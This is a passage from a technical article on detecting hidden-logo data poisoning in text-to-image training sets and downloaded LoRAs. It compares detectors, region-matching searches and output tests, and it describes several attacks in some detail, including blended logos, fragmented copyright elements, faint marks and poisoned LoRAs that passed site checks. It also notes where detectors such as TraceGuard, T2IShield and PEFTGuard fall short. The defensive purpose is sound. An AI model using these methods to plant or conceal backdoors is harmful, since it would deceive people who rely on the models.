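Both methods missed images that a second pass would probably catch. After finding a logo, a person can recheck the images the model accepted earlier, asking specifically about that logo.

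The test was a demonstration on a few examples, with no error rates, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o would miss a repeated logo or object to a harmless one, such as the Apple logo in a set with many laptops. Jang and colleagues concluded that set-level screening is the only effective defence against their attack, but that most forms of it aren't very practical. Long contexts need a lot of computing, so the researchers left an efficient method to later work.

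Anyone repeating the test has to decide how many images to show at once. A group can reveal a repetition only if at least two of its images have the logo. For a random group of $n$ images, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-r)^n-n\,r\,(1-r)^{n-1}$$

| Images in the group | Ratio of 25% | Ratio of 5% | Ratio of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 98% | 26% | 1.7% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 72% | 8.9% |

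Groups of four are therefore far too small unless the ratio is high. If 3,000 images are split into 60 groups of 50, about 43 groups would contain a repetition at a ratio of 5%, and about five would at 1%. However, a model that receives 50 images at once may process each at a lower resolution, which can make a small emblem disappear.

It would probably also help to ask which symbols appear in more than one image, instead of whether the images look natural.

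### What the published detectors look for

No one appears to have published a set-level detector of trigger-free visual patterns since Silent Branding came out in March 2025. Much of the recent work on text-to-image models looks for suspicious prompts instead. For example, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) proposes a way to recognize prompts that contain a trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its detector on five attacks that all use triggers, such as the words "cool car" or an invisible character. These methods depend on a difference between normal and triggered prompts, which doesn't exist if a model draws a logo under ordinary prompts.

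TraceGuard, the system that Li and colleagues built, does compare examples across a whole dataset before training. It computes six features for each image and its caption, using embeddings from CLIP. One feature measures whether images that look alike also have similar captions:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)} v_i\cdot v_j$$

$N(i)$ is the set of the $k=10$ images whose embeddings are closest to that of image $i$, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the caption embeddings, scaled to length 1. If a picture of a dog has the caption "a cat", its neighbours are mostly dogs with dog captions, so $S$ is low. Another feature finds similar captions and compares their images. Two more measure other disagreements between image neighbours and caption neighbours. The last two measure how common a short caption phrase is in the dataset and whether deleting one would make the caption fit the neighbouring images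 better.

An unusual value for one feature often has a harmless cause, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and looks for examples near the top of several. It also checks whether the suspicious examples share an uncommon phrase. It uses the rankings and any shared phrase to decide which examples to remove and how many, without knowing what fraction of the dataset is poisoned.

Across 19 attack configurations, Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In a set of 3,000 images with 150 poisoned, TraceGuard would remove about 148 poisoned images and 154 clean ones at its average rates.

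None of the 19 configurations involved a text-to-image model. The attacks targeted models that match images with text, like CLIP, or vision-language models that write captions and answers. In some attacks, such as BadCLIP, the captions read naturally but connect a visual trigger with the attacker's target text. Two attacks altered only images and had no captions, so Li and colleagues paired each image with a prompt naming its category to apply TraceGuard. TraceGuard then caught all the poisoned images, but this is a different task from finding a small logo in thousands of images with ordinary captions.

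TraceGuard would probably miss the logos in a trigger-free attack. The captions don't change, so the frequency of every phrase stays the same. The other features depend on which images are neighbours, and a small logo should rarely change an image's neighbours.

TraceGuard's results also vary a lot with the conditions. It caught none of the poisoned examples from the BadCLIP++ attack at any of the four ratios tested below 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. It also removed 5 to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixed one when the data contained no poisoning, so a removal is not evidence of an attack. For ToxicTextCLIP, another of the 19 configurations, it removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

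### Why whole-image comparison misses a small logo

Like most programs that remove duplicates, TraceGuard gives each image a single embedding. To find near-copies in MONET, Aubin and colleagues used SSCD, a network trained to recognize copies of an image after changes such as cropping. They linked images with a similarity of at least 0.75 and kept one image from each linked group, which removed 5.22 million images.

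This method easily links an altered photograph with its original. But if someone added the same star to a photograph of a dog on a beach and one of a kitchen, their similarity would stay far below 0.75, so the program would keep both and report nothing.

MONET includes SSCD, CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings for every image, along with indexes for searching them quickly. (DINOv2 is a network that learned to describe images without captions.) These save a lot of computing when looking for near-copies or similar scenes. But each embedding represents a whole image, so they are poorly suited to finding a small logo that appears in different scenes.

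Even without clutter, an image's embedding can change when the object fills less of it. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) pasted an unchanged picture of an object onto larger and larger grey canvases. As the object's share of the canvas fell from all of it to 1/36, the similarity between the embeddings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, fell to 0.77.

They also rendered 3,021 objects at five camera distances and tested whether twelve networks could find the same object at a different distance. When the largest distance was 3.3 times the smallest, the best network ranked the right image first only 12.6% of the time. Cropping both images tightly around the object solved most of the problem. It reduced DINOv3's failure rate from 21.5% to 4.0% in a comparison with a smaller collection of images.

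Comparing parts of images also helps with real photographs. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divided each image into grids of patches and compared every patch with a picture of the wanted object. On ILIAS, a collection of photographs of particular objects, this raised mean average precision from 40.6% to 57.5% for DINOv2 and from 31.6% to 53.4% for CLIP. Mean average precision is higher when the right images appear nearer the top of the results. The gains were especially large for objects that were off-centre or partly hidden. *ObjEmbed* (2026) goes further by giving each object in an image its own embedding. In its examples, it found small objects that a leading whole-image model missed.

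These experiments all start with an object to search for. Someone vetting a dataset doesn't know what the logo looks like, so they have to use each region of each image as a search query.

### Matching regions across images

The procedure below combines parts that researchers have tested separately. It is a proposal, and its error rates on a poisoned dataset are unknown.

The search starts by choosing image regions to compare. An open-vocabulary detector finds objects that match a written description, without a fixed list of categories. Jang and colleagues used one, OWLv2, with the word "logo" to measure how often their models drew a logo. Accepting low-confidence detections reduces missed logos but leaves more regions to compare.

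The detector may not recognize some injected patterns as logos. In one tarot card, the NVIDIA logo became a crown on a figure's head, which a search for "logo" could easily miss. Adding a grid of overlapping windows, in at least two sizes, is safer because the regions then cover the whole picture. The MONET dataset's annotations can supply more regions, since they mark the positions of objects in 80 everyday categories. The user would still have to compute new embeddings for these regions.

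The next step is to compute an embedding for each cropped region. DINOv2 and SSCD are both reasonable choices, but they produce different errors. Jang and colleagues found that DINOv2 often matched the yellow Hugging Face logo with other yellow circles. SSCD is not very sensitive to text. Aubin and colleagues describe two bar charts with different titles and data that had an SSCD similarity of 0.92 because their layout was the same. SSCD might therefore match two round badges that carry different names. Keeping only the matches found with both networks should remove many false ones, but it would also lose some true ones. The 0.75 threshold for SSCD comes from whole images and may not suit small crops.

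A program then links each region to its closest matches in other images. Near-copies have to be removed before this step, because two copies of one photograph match in every region and would fill the results with useless links.

The simplest way to turn links into groups is to put two regions in the same group if any chain of links connects them, but one false link can then merge two unrelated groups. A stricter method accepts only cliques, in which every member links directly to every other. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* used cliques to find repeated backgrounds in generated product pictures, after masking out the product and comparing the rest of each picture. Cliques are less suitable for logos that vary in size and style, since one missed link splits a group. DBSCAN, a common clustering method, is a compromise that looks for regions with at least a minimum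 number of close neighbours.

Finally, a person looks at the groups, starting with the largest. It helps to put the crops side by side, with the full images and captions next to them.

The closest published method comes from research on graphic design. In *Niche vs. Cliché*, Siglidis and Belongie (2026) searched 160,742 film posters for recurring motifs, such as a raised fist or an eye in the centre. They cut each poster into 13 overlapping windows, embedded the windows and the whole posters with DINOv3, and clustered the embeddings with DBSCAN. They then used a vision-language model to name what up to six typical posters from each cluster had in common and to check that name against the other posters. Finally, they trained a simple classifier for each motif to find more examples, and kept only those that passed a check by the vision-language model.

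Searching the whole dataset took 7.4 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of images, a set of 3,000 would take about eight minutes, and the Midjourney set of 1.2 million would take about 55 hours. The method found 11 of the 14 motifs that people had labelled in some of the posters.

These results suggest that searching for unknown repetitions is computationally feasible, but they don't show that the search would find hidden logos. A centred eye takes up far more of a poster than a logo does of a street scene, and 13 windows may be too coarse for a small emblem. Siglidis and Belongie also erased the lettering on the posters beforehand because it can create false matches. In a suspect dataset, this could erase a logo that contains letters.

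### Counting pairs in a set of 3,000 images

Groups are much more informative than single matches, as counting the pairs shows. A set of $N$ images has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so 3,000 images make 4,498,500 pairs. If $m$ images carry the logo, $m(m-1)/2$ of the pairs share it.

Suppose the search links every pair of images that share a logo, but also wrongly links one in every 10,000 other pairs, at random. This rate is only an illustration.

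| | Ratio of 25% | Ratio of 5% | Ratio of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the logo | 750 | 150 | 30 |
| Pairs that share it | 280,875 | 11,175 | 435 |
| True links for each of these images | 749 | 149 | 29 |
| False links for an average image | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At a ratio of 25%, about 6% of all pairs share the logo, so true links far outnumber false ones. At 1%, there are 435 true links and about 450 false ones, so about half the links a person checked in random order would be wrong.

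Each of the 30 poisoned images has 29 true links, while an average image has 0.3 false ones. Counting links per image therefore separates poisoned images from the rest almost perfectly, even though half of the links are false.

This still works if the search is much less reliable. Suppose it finds the logo in only 18 of the 30 images and links only half of the pairs among those 18. Those 18 images then have an average of 8.5 true links each. A rule that flags any image with five or more links would catch about 17 or 18 of them. If false links occur at random, the rule would also flag about one clean image in every 20 such sets.

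Comparing regions makes it harder to keep false links rare. With ten regions per image, each pair of images involves 100 comparisons. To link only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs of images, the program must wrongly match no more than about one in a million pairs of regions.

Detection depends more on how far the poisoning ratio exceeds the rate of false links than on the size of the dataset. If the dataset is ten times as large and the poisoning ratio is the same, an image has about ten times as many true links and ten times as many false ones. A person can therefore start with a random sample of 3,000 images from a much larger set. If 1% of the full set carries the logo, the sample should contain about 30 examples, the same as in the calculation above.

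### Repetitions that nobody planted

The main weakness of the calculation is that it assumes false links are random, which they aren't in real datasets. If 40 photographs show laptops with an Apple logo, each has 39 links, more than the 29 for each image in the poisoned group. Counting links can therefore find repeated patterns but can't determine whether someone planted them.

Repeated patterns are very common even in data that no one has attacked. Siglidis and Belongie found recurring motifs in 91,265 of the 160,742 film posters, or 57%. Their method looks for features larger than logos, but a search for small regions would have similar problems. All the tarot cards have a border, so every card could link to the other 77. An artist's signature recurs across that artist's pictures, and image generators often repeat the same faces or ornaments.

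A pattern's position can rule out some of these. Borders, signatures and agency watermarks usually stay in the same part of every picture, unlike blended logos, so a person can mask that part before searching again.

The objects that carry the mark also help indicate whether it is suspicious. A real brand appears mainly on its own products, so an Apple logo on 40 laptops needs no explanation. An unknown emblem on a backpack, a wall and a boat is much more suspicious, especially if it appears in both photographs and drawings, or in pictures that supposedly come from unrelated sources. This doesn't prove tampering, since a company can put its logo on almost anything, but it helps in choosing which groups to compare with original images first.

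Running the same search on a trusted dataset with similar subjects shows more realistically how often false links occur and how large groups get without a hidden mark. A person can then test the search by adding a known mark to some of the trusted images, such as 30 of 3,000. If the marked images form a clear group, the search can probably find similar marks that appear in 1% of images.

### Grouping images by the words in their captions

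An attacker may put the logo only in pictures of one subject, which makes the attack much more effective when only a small share of the whole dataset contains the logo. Searching each subject separately makes the logo easier to detect, because it appears in a larger share of that subject's pictures than of the whole dataset.

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 images carry a logo, and all 30 are among the 60 whose captions contain the word "backpack". These 30 images form 435 pairs that share the logo, out of nearly 4.5 million pairs in the whole set. Searching only the 60 backpack images leaves 1,770 pairs, and about a quarter of them share the logo. At a false-link rate of one in 10,000, the other 1,335 pairs would produce about 0.13 false links on average.

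A person may not need a special program to check a group this small. Sixty backpack pictures fit on a few screens, and half of them would have the same emblem. Grouping the images would also help a vision-language model. A random 50 images from the whole set have only a 9% chance of containing two poisoned ones, while 50 of the backpack pictures would contain about 25.

Grouping images is even more useful in a very large dataset. If 600 of 1.2 million images contain the logo, a random sample of 3,000 will include an average of 1.5 of them. But if all 600 are among the 1,200 images whose captions contain a particular word, half the images in that group will have the logo.

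It makes sense to start with objects on which a logo looks natural, such as clothing, bags, cups, packaging and vehicles, and with the subjects the finished model is meant to draw. A program can then go through the other common nouns in the captions. Synonyms such as "backpack" and "rucksack" can split a group, so they should be combined. Grouping the captions by their embeddings does this automatically.

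Common phrases are worth checking too. In one version of their attack, Jang and colleagues added "4K, high quality" only to the captions of poisoned images. In such a dataset, the images with this harmless-looking phrase would be almost exactly the poisoned ones. TraceGuard might work better here than on unchanged captions, because two of its features measure this kind of repetition. If many clean captions also contain the phrase, the logo will be less common among the images captioned with it, but still more common than in the dataset as a whole.

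A genuine brand's logo can also stand out more within a subject. Ten of the 60 backpacks might come from one manufacturer. If the logo always appears on the same model, that is probably why. The same emblem on many different designs, especially in pictures from unrelated sources, is harder to explain.

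## Testing the fine-tuned model

A logo that every check of the training images missed can still appear in the fine-tuned model's pictures. Unlike someone inspecting the dataset, a person testing the model can also choose the prompts and generate as many pictures as needed. The basic test is to generate a few hundred pictures from ordinary prompts with both the fine-tuned model and the original, then look for anything that recurs only in the fine-tuned model's pictures.

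### Comparing the new model with the original

A number called the seed determines the random noise from which a picture starts. If the original and fine-tuned models get the same prompt and seed, their pictures usually have a similar layout, unless the fine-tuning changed the style a lot. Differences such as an emblem on one of two similar backpacks are then easy to notice side by side. If the fine-tuned model uses a LoRA, setting the LoRA's strength to 0 gives the original model for this comparison.

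Fine-tuning is supposed to change the pictures, so a single difference from the original model's output is weak evidence of a hidden pattern. A model trained on the tarot deck, for example, will draw borders and heavy outlines that the original didn't. The same small detail in several otherwise unrelated pictures is the sign to look for. If there is time for a second training run, a model fine-tuned the same way on a trusted set of similar pictures is an even better comparison than the original model, because it shows which changes come from fine-tuning in general.

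The prompts should be varied and shouldn't mention logos or brands. Many should describe things that look natural with a logo, such as bags, mugs, shirts and vans. If the model has a style word, some prompts should include it, since a logo hidden in a style dataset may appear only when the prompt asks for that style.

The prompts should also cover the common nouns in the training captions, in case an attacker marked only one subject. When Jang and colleagues put their logo only on pictures of backpacks, altering 1% of the training images produced a logo inclusion rate of 8.5%. The rate rose to 61.0% when they altered 10% of the images, and to 78.5% at 25%. With the right prompts, testing the model can therefore reveal a pattern faster than browsing the training data at random. At 10%, the logo was in one training image out of ten, but in about six out of ten images generated from backpack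 prompts.

### How many pictures to generate

Image models often put meaningless badges on bags or shop signs, so someone who doesn't know the logo usually has no reason to single it out until it appears again on a different object. To calculate the chance of seeing it at least twice, we can use the formula for groups of training images, replacing the poisoning ratio with the share of generated pictures that contain the logo.

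| Share of pictures with the logo | Pictures for a 95% chance of one or more | Pictures for a 95% chance of two or more | Chance of two or more in 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 25.6% | 11 | 17 | over 99.9% |
| 10.5% | 28 | 44 | 97% |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 72% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 9% |

Jang and colleagues measured the first three rates for SDXL with all, half and a quarter of the Midjourney images poisoned. Fifty pictures are enough to detect a logo at any of these rates, but a logo that appears in 1% of pictures would usually not appear among them. Generating 473 pictures takes about 40 minutes at five seconds each.

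These figures assume that the reviewer notices every logo. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, a rate of 10.5% is effectively 5.25%, and the chance of noticing at least two in 50 pictures falls from 97% to about 75%. Viewing the pictures in a grid helps, and so does running the search for repeated regions that works on training images.

Many people who fine-tune a model look at a few sample pictures after each training epoch, which is a much weaker test. When a quarter of the Midjourney images were poisoned, a logo first appeared in Jang and colleagues' four-picture samples after 28 epochs on average, although 10.5% of the pictures in their larger test already had one after 20. For the tarot deck, the first logo appeared in the small samples after about 82 epochs on average, although 14.25% of the pictures in the larger test had one after 50. The two tests used different prompts, which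 may explain part of the gap, but four pictures are clearly too few for a reliable check.

If 300 pictures contain no recurring mark, any such mark probably appears in fewer than 1% of the pictures the model makes from that mix of prompts. The model could still add a logo to a subject that few of the prompts mention. If a logo appears in 8.5% of backpack pictures, a tester needs 54 backpack pictures for a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice. Testing 40 subjects this thoroughly would take 2,160 pictures, so it makes sense to start with the subjects people will use the model for.

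### Counting a logo after finding it

Jang and colleagues' logo detector can't replace this search because it needs a reference image of the logo. The researchers had one because they chose the logo, but someone vetting an unknown model doesn't have one.

Once a reviewer has seen a suspicious mark two or three times, they can crop out the clearest example and use it as a reference for a detector, which then counts the mark in a few thousand new pictures from both models. Jang and colleagues made the matches more reliable by adding versions of the logo in other styles to their references. The count should exclude the pictures in which the reviewer first noticed the mark, because including them would make the rate look too high. If the training images are available, the reviewer can also use the crop as a target for data attribution, which estimates how much each training image contributed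 to an output.

### Logos that ordinary models already draw

Some logos appear in pictures generated by models that nobody has poisoned. To measure how often this happens, Chang and colleagues examined 79,200 generated pictures by hand. They prompted nine models for a girl with each of 30 products, such as a can of cola, a laptop or a luxury car. They ran each prompt unchanged, with the words "with brand" added, and with the words "without brand" added. For each version, they generated 160 pictures with each of the five open models and 20 with each of the four commercial ones.

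The table shows how often four of the open models drew a clearly recognizable logo when the prompt didn't mention brands.

| Product in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can of cola | 9.4% | 40.6% | 73.8% | 59.4% |
| Laptop | 1.3% | 6.3% | 11.9% | 24.4% |
| Luxury SUV | 2.5% | 13.1% | 0% | 35.0% |
| Luxury bag with monogram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.3% |
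| Smartphone | 0% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Energy drink | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The more realistic models generally drew more logos, probably because real cola cans and laptops have them. For nearly every product on which logos appeared, one brand accounted for more than 73% of them, often far above its market share. The rates also differ greatly between models and products, so one model's rate does not reliably predict another's. Among the commercial models, Midjourney drew a logo on 85% of its laptops and DALL-E 3 on none.

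Adding "without brand" to the prompt doesn't reliably remove the logos. It cut the logo rate for cola from 73.8% to zero in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but raised the rate for laptops from 11.9% to 59.4%. So a model that still draws a logo with this kind of prompt isn't necessarily poisoned.

These baselines make a finding about a famous logo hard to interpret. Suppose FLUX draws a logo on 24.4% of laptops before fine-tuning and on 34.4% afterwards. Detecting an increase of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 325 laptop pictures from each model. Even a clear increase might not come from a pattern hidden in the data, since fine-tuning on sharper photographs could make the model better at drawing logos it had already learned.

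An unknown symbol is much easier to interpret because the original model should almost never draw it. If the symbol appears in 10% of the fine-tuned model's pictures, 46 pictures give a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice. Finding none in several hundred pictures from the original model would be strong evidence that the symbol came from the fine-tuning. The symbol could still be harmless, such as the signature of an artist whose work is in the dataset.

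The object a logo appears on also matters, as it does in the training images. An Apple logo on a loaf of bread would be nearly as informative as an unknown emblem.

### Why benchmark scores miss an added logo

People often choose a model by its scores, and fine-tuners use them to check that training went well. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poisoned model would score badly. They fine-tuned SDXL to draw a Nike logo on a boy's shirt when the prompt contained the word "boy". The logo appeared in 96.9% of test pictures for such prompts, up from 0.9% before fine-tuning.

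The researchers found no public benchmark-based leaderboard for text-to-image models, so they ranked a set of representative models themselves, using 5,000 images from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. One ranking used the CLIP score, and the other used FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. After the poisoning, SDXL rose from sixth to fourth place in the CLIP ranking and dropped modestly in the FID ranking.

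The fine-tuning pictures came from another image generator, and the rise may have occurred because learning from them made SDXL follow prompts more closely. The logo probably didn't cause it, since most of the 5,000 captions probably don't mention a boy and the logo would have had little chance to appear.

Even if every caption had mentioned a boy, the CLIP score would probably not have revealed the logo, just as it didn't with Silent Branding, because the pictures would still have contained everything described in the prompts. FID could detect a change across thousands of pictures, but a slightly worse score would not show that a logo caused it.

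The logo was nevertheless easy to find for anyone who knew about it. Suri and colleagues simulated a contest in which people compare pictures from anonymous models. They identified their own model every time by entering prompts with "boy" and looking for the Nike logo. A vetter who tries the right prompt sees the same evidence, but has to notice the logo without knowing what to look for.

### Why defences against triggers don't fit

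Most published tests for a poisoned model, like the prompt detectors mentioned earlier, look for an input to which the model reacts abnormally.

*T2IShield* (2024) examines cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. For "a red bus by the sea", the maps for "bus" and "sea" normally highlight different areas. A trigger can dominate the prompt so strongly that the maps for all the words look alike. *T2IShield* calls this the "assimilation phenomenon". *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains T2IShield's two tests. The first uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, to measure how consistent the maps are. The second uses a covariance matrix to measure how the maps' structure varies.

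UFID, another defence, generates several variations of a picture and measures the similarity between every pair. According to *Trigger without Trace* (2025), it relies on the fact that a triggered prompt produces much the same picture even when reworded. For example, if the trigger always produces one particular cat, changing the rest of the prompt makes little difference. An ordinary prompt produces more varied pictures.

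TERD tries to reconstruct a trigger that an attacker has hidden in the random noise that generation starts from. Chen and colleagues list it among defences that work only for models that process pixels directly, which would exclude Stable Diffusion and most other models that people fine-tune at home.

These methods can't detect a logo added by trigger-free poisoning. Each word in the prompt still affects its own part of the picture, so the attention maps should look normal. Rewording the prompt still changes the picture, and a backpack and a street scene look hardly more alike when both carry the same small emblem. The starting noise is also ordinary. Only a comparison with a different model can show that the logo is abnormal.

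These defences can also miss attacks that do use a trigger. According to *PEPPER* (2025), T2IShield is ineffective against two kinds of attack that don't make the attention maps alike. The same paper describes another defence that works well when the attack replaces the whole picture, but less well when it changes only a part, as a logo on a shirt would.

### When a model draws a pattern more often than its training data

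A poisoned model sometimes exaggerates the pattern, which makes testing its output more effective. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten categories, including garbage trucks. They added a fixed visual pattern to some pictures from the other nine and captioned those pictures as garbage trucks. They left the real garbage truck pictures unaltered.

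With 10% of the training set poisoned, the fine-tuned model generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "A photo of a garbage truck". The pattern appeared in 73.4% of them. In 54% of the pictures, it came with the wrong object, as the false captions would suggest. In another 19.4%, it appeared on a garbage truck, a combination absent from the training data.

Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification" and propose using it to detect poisoned training data. Comparing 73.4% with 10% overstates the increase, however, because all the poisoned pictures had the same caption. If the ten categories were about equally large, roughly half of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks carried the pattern, so the model drew it about one and a half times as often as it appeared under that caption.

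Silent Branding showed the opposite in its trigger-free tests, where models drew the logo about half as often as it appeared in the data. Guidance, a standard technique for making pictures follow their prompts, may explain part of this difference. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=f_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\big(f_\theta(z_t,t,c)-f_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

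The guidance weight $w$ is usually well above 1, so guidance strengthens a pattern that is common under one caption and rare elsewhere, because the pattern is part of the difference between the two predictions. A pattern that is equally common under every caption contributes about the same to both predictions and mostly cancels out.

By this reasoning, amplification should help reveal a logo that an attacker attached to one subject, but not one spread evenly over the dataset. Generating some of the test pictures with a higher guidance weight might bring out the first kind, although very high weights distort pictures. Pan and colleagues used a fixed mark with false captions, so their percentages may not apply to a blended logo with true captions.

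At the lowest poisoning ratio, 1%, most of the pictures with the pattern did match the prompt. This is closer to the case of a hidden logo, where the user gets the picture they asked for with something added. The quality scores didn't reveal this attack either. At a ratio of 10%, the clean and poisoned models both had an FID of 22.9 on ordinary prompts.

### Models from someone else

People who download a finished model or LoRA usually can't inspect its training images, so they depend more on testing its output. Such downloads are common. In May 2025, Suri and colleagues counted 76,372 text-to-image models on Hugging Face, of which 47,327 were modified versions of other models. The modified versions accounted for about 3.7 million of the 27.5 million downloads that month.

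The sites' checks offer little protection against hidden behaviour. Chen and colleagues made LoRAs that worked as advertised but also had a planted function, and uploaded them privately to Civitai and LibLib, where all of them passed. The sites checked images and compared file hashes to catch reposted work, but they didn't inspect the weights. The team deleted its uploads after the tests and didn't study whether later scans or user reports would have exposed them. Both companies acknowledged the findings but gave no detailed plans to fix the problem.

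In tests on Civitai, one group of these LoRAs drew a brand's logo in 96% to 100% of pictures when the prompt contained an everyday trigger word. Clean LoRAs drew the same brand in about 4% of pictures, which is another natural baseline. The logo also appeared in 4% to 9% of pictures whose prompts didn't contain the trigger word. At a rate of 6%, a tester who generates 78 pictures from neutral prompts has a 95% chance of seeing the logo at least twice, so ordinary testing could expose such a LoRA even if the tester never guesses the word.

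The leak rate depended on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. It was between 8% and 10% with three samplers, but 23% and 24% with two others. Each figure comes from 100 pictures, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be chance. Dividing the test pictures among several samplers requires nothing extra and may expose a planted logo sooner.

The LoRA's strength matters even more. In three of Chen and colleagues' four test cases, the planted behaviour almost never appeared at a strength of 0.5 but appeared in over 90% of pictures at 1. A tester should therefore use a strength of at least 1, even if the page recommends less. The tester should also ask whether the LoRA is a merge of others, because the planted behaviour survived five merges in a row with clean LoRAs.

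Other LoRAs in the study didn't leak at all. If a planted function responds only to a secret phrase, testers won't find it with any realistic number of neutral prompts. Chen and colleagues also tried inspecting the weights with PEFTGuard, a program that learns to distinguish clean LoRAs from poisoned ones. They trained it on 200 of each and tested it on 50 of each. In its best configurations, it caught every poisoned LoRA but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones. When the poisoned LoRAs had a different target from those in its training data, it flagged 22 of the clean ones. At that false-positive rate, if one LoRA in 100 were poisoned, only about 2% of the flagged LoRAs would be poisoned.

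### Marks too faint to notice

A reviewer can also miss a mark that is present in most of a model's pictures. In their study of CuePoison, the attack that trains a model to leave faint logos for an image editor to pick up, Sun and colleagues added faint patterns to finished pictures and asked 30 volunteers whether they could see them. When the pattern differed from its surroundings by 5 levels out of 255, the volunteers missed 70% to 88% of the marks, depending on the pattern. At 10 levels, they missed 30% to 67%.

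They then tested pictures from models trained to produce such marks. An attack counted as successful if an editor turned the faint mark into a visible object or logo. In 63.66% of the successful attacks, the volunteers hadn't noticed the mark before the edit.

Looking at many pictures helps less with a faint mark than with a visible logo, because a reviewer who misses the mark in one picture will probably miss it in the next for the same reason. If the chance of noticing it were 12% for each picture, independent of the others, 50 pictures would usually be enough to notice it twice, but a reviewer can't count on that here. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for would probably also do worse than the volunteers, who were asked about a particular pattern.

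Increasing the contrast is a simple way to make a faint mark visible. If the brightness of a plain wall varies by only 10 levels, stretching those levels over the full range of 0 to 255 turns a difference of 5 into about 127. The test should therefore include prompts for plain backgrounds, which have little detail to hide a faint shape. It is best to save these pictures without lossy compression, which can erase the mark or leave blocky traces that look like one.

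An image editor can also be used to detect the hidden mark, since the attack relies on the editor's response to it, but the request has to suit the hidden brand. When a picture contained a very faint Mercedes-Benz logo, Gemini drew the logo in 45% of cases when asked to add a car, but in only 3% when asked to add a laptop. Someone who doesn't know the brand would have to request many kinds of object. They would also have to repeat the same edits on the original model's pictures for comparison, because across the six patterns in the study, Gemini drew the target in 12.9% of edits even when the picture contained no hidden mark.

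## Finding and removing the poisoned images

A clear example of the suspicious pattern makes the remaining copies much easier to find. In a set of 3,000 images with ten regions each, comparing the example with every region takes 30,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair of regions takes about 450 million. Searching with the example can also find a logo in an image that matched no other image in the first, pairwise search.

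### Searching with a known example

The detector that Jang and colleagues used to count logos in a model's pictures can also search training images. It computes an embedding $e_b$ for each region $b$ that might show a logo, then averages the region's similarity to $K$ reference pictures of the logo, whose embeddings are $e_1$ to $e_K$:

$$s(b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e_b\cdot e_k}{\|e_b\|\,\|e_k\|}$$

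The reference images show the logo redrawn in ten styles, some borrowed from the dataset. This helps because a logo in a woodcut can look quite unlike the same logo in a photograph. However, averaging similarity across the references lowers the score of a woodcut logo that matches two of them closely and the other eight poorly. Using the highest similarity instead would keep such matches but let in more accidental ones.

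The detector has two thresholds. The first is the minimum confidence for treating a region as a logo, which Jang and colleagues set very low. The second applies to $s(b)$, and they set it to 0.4 when making the poisoned images and to a stricter 0.5 when measuring the attack. Human judges agreed with about 85% of the images flagged at 0.5, so about 15% were probably false alarms. A looser threshold would raise that share.

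A strict threshold makes sense for counting logos, since false alarms inflate the count, but a looser one is better for removing them. A person can dismiss a false alarm in a second or two, while a missed logo stays in the training set. Suppose that 150 of 3,000 images carry the logo. A strict threshold might flag 141 images, of which 120 (85%) are poisoned, and a loose one might flag 500, of which 140 are poisoned. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 85%.) Checking 500 crops at two seconds each takes about 17 minutes and finds 20 more poisoned images than the strict threshold would.

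A reviewer can look for logos that the detector missed by sorting the unflagged images by score and viewing them from the highest score down until a few hundred in a row are clean. Any logo found this way can be added to the references for a second search. As a final check, the reviewer can view a random sample of the remaining images. If 300 sampled images contain no logo, the share of remaining images with one is probably below 1%, although 1% of 2,500 images is still 25.

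### When the pattern is in pieces

A crop is a good reference only if the pattern is one compact object. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, SilentBadDiffusion, that has no such object. The hypothetical attacker owns the copyright in a picture and wants a model to reproduce it so that they can sue whoever trained the model. Software divides the picture into about five elements and puts each one into new scenes, with captions that mention that element. When a prompt lists all the elements, the trained model puts them back together.

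None of the training images is a copy of the protected picture. The closest ones have an average similarity to it of about 0.44 on SSCD, a copy-detection network, and Wang and colleagues count an image as a copy only above 0.5. In a test with 400 Pokémon pictures, when the whole dataset was ranked by similarity to the target, the closest poisoned image came about 18th on average with SSCD and about 74th with CLIP, so someone searching with the entire picture would see many clean images first. Searching for each element separately should work better, because the elements are visible in the poisoned images, but the paper doesn't test this.

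### Tracing an output back to the training images

Data attribution starts from an unwanted output and estimates how much each training image contributed to it. TRAK, a widely used method, compares how the images affect the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on the images looking alike. *CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

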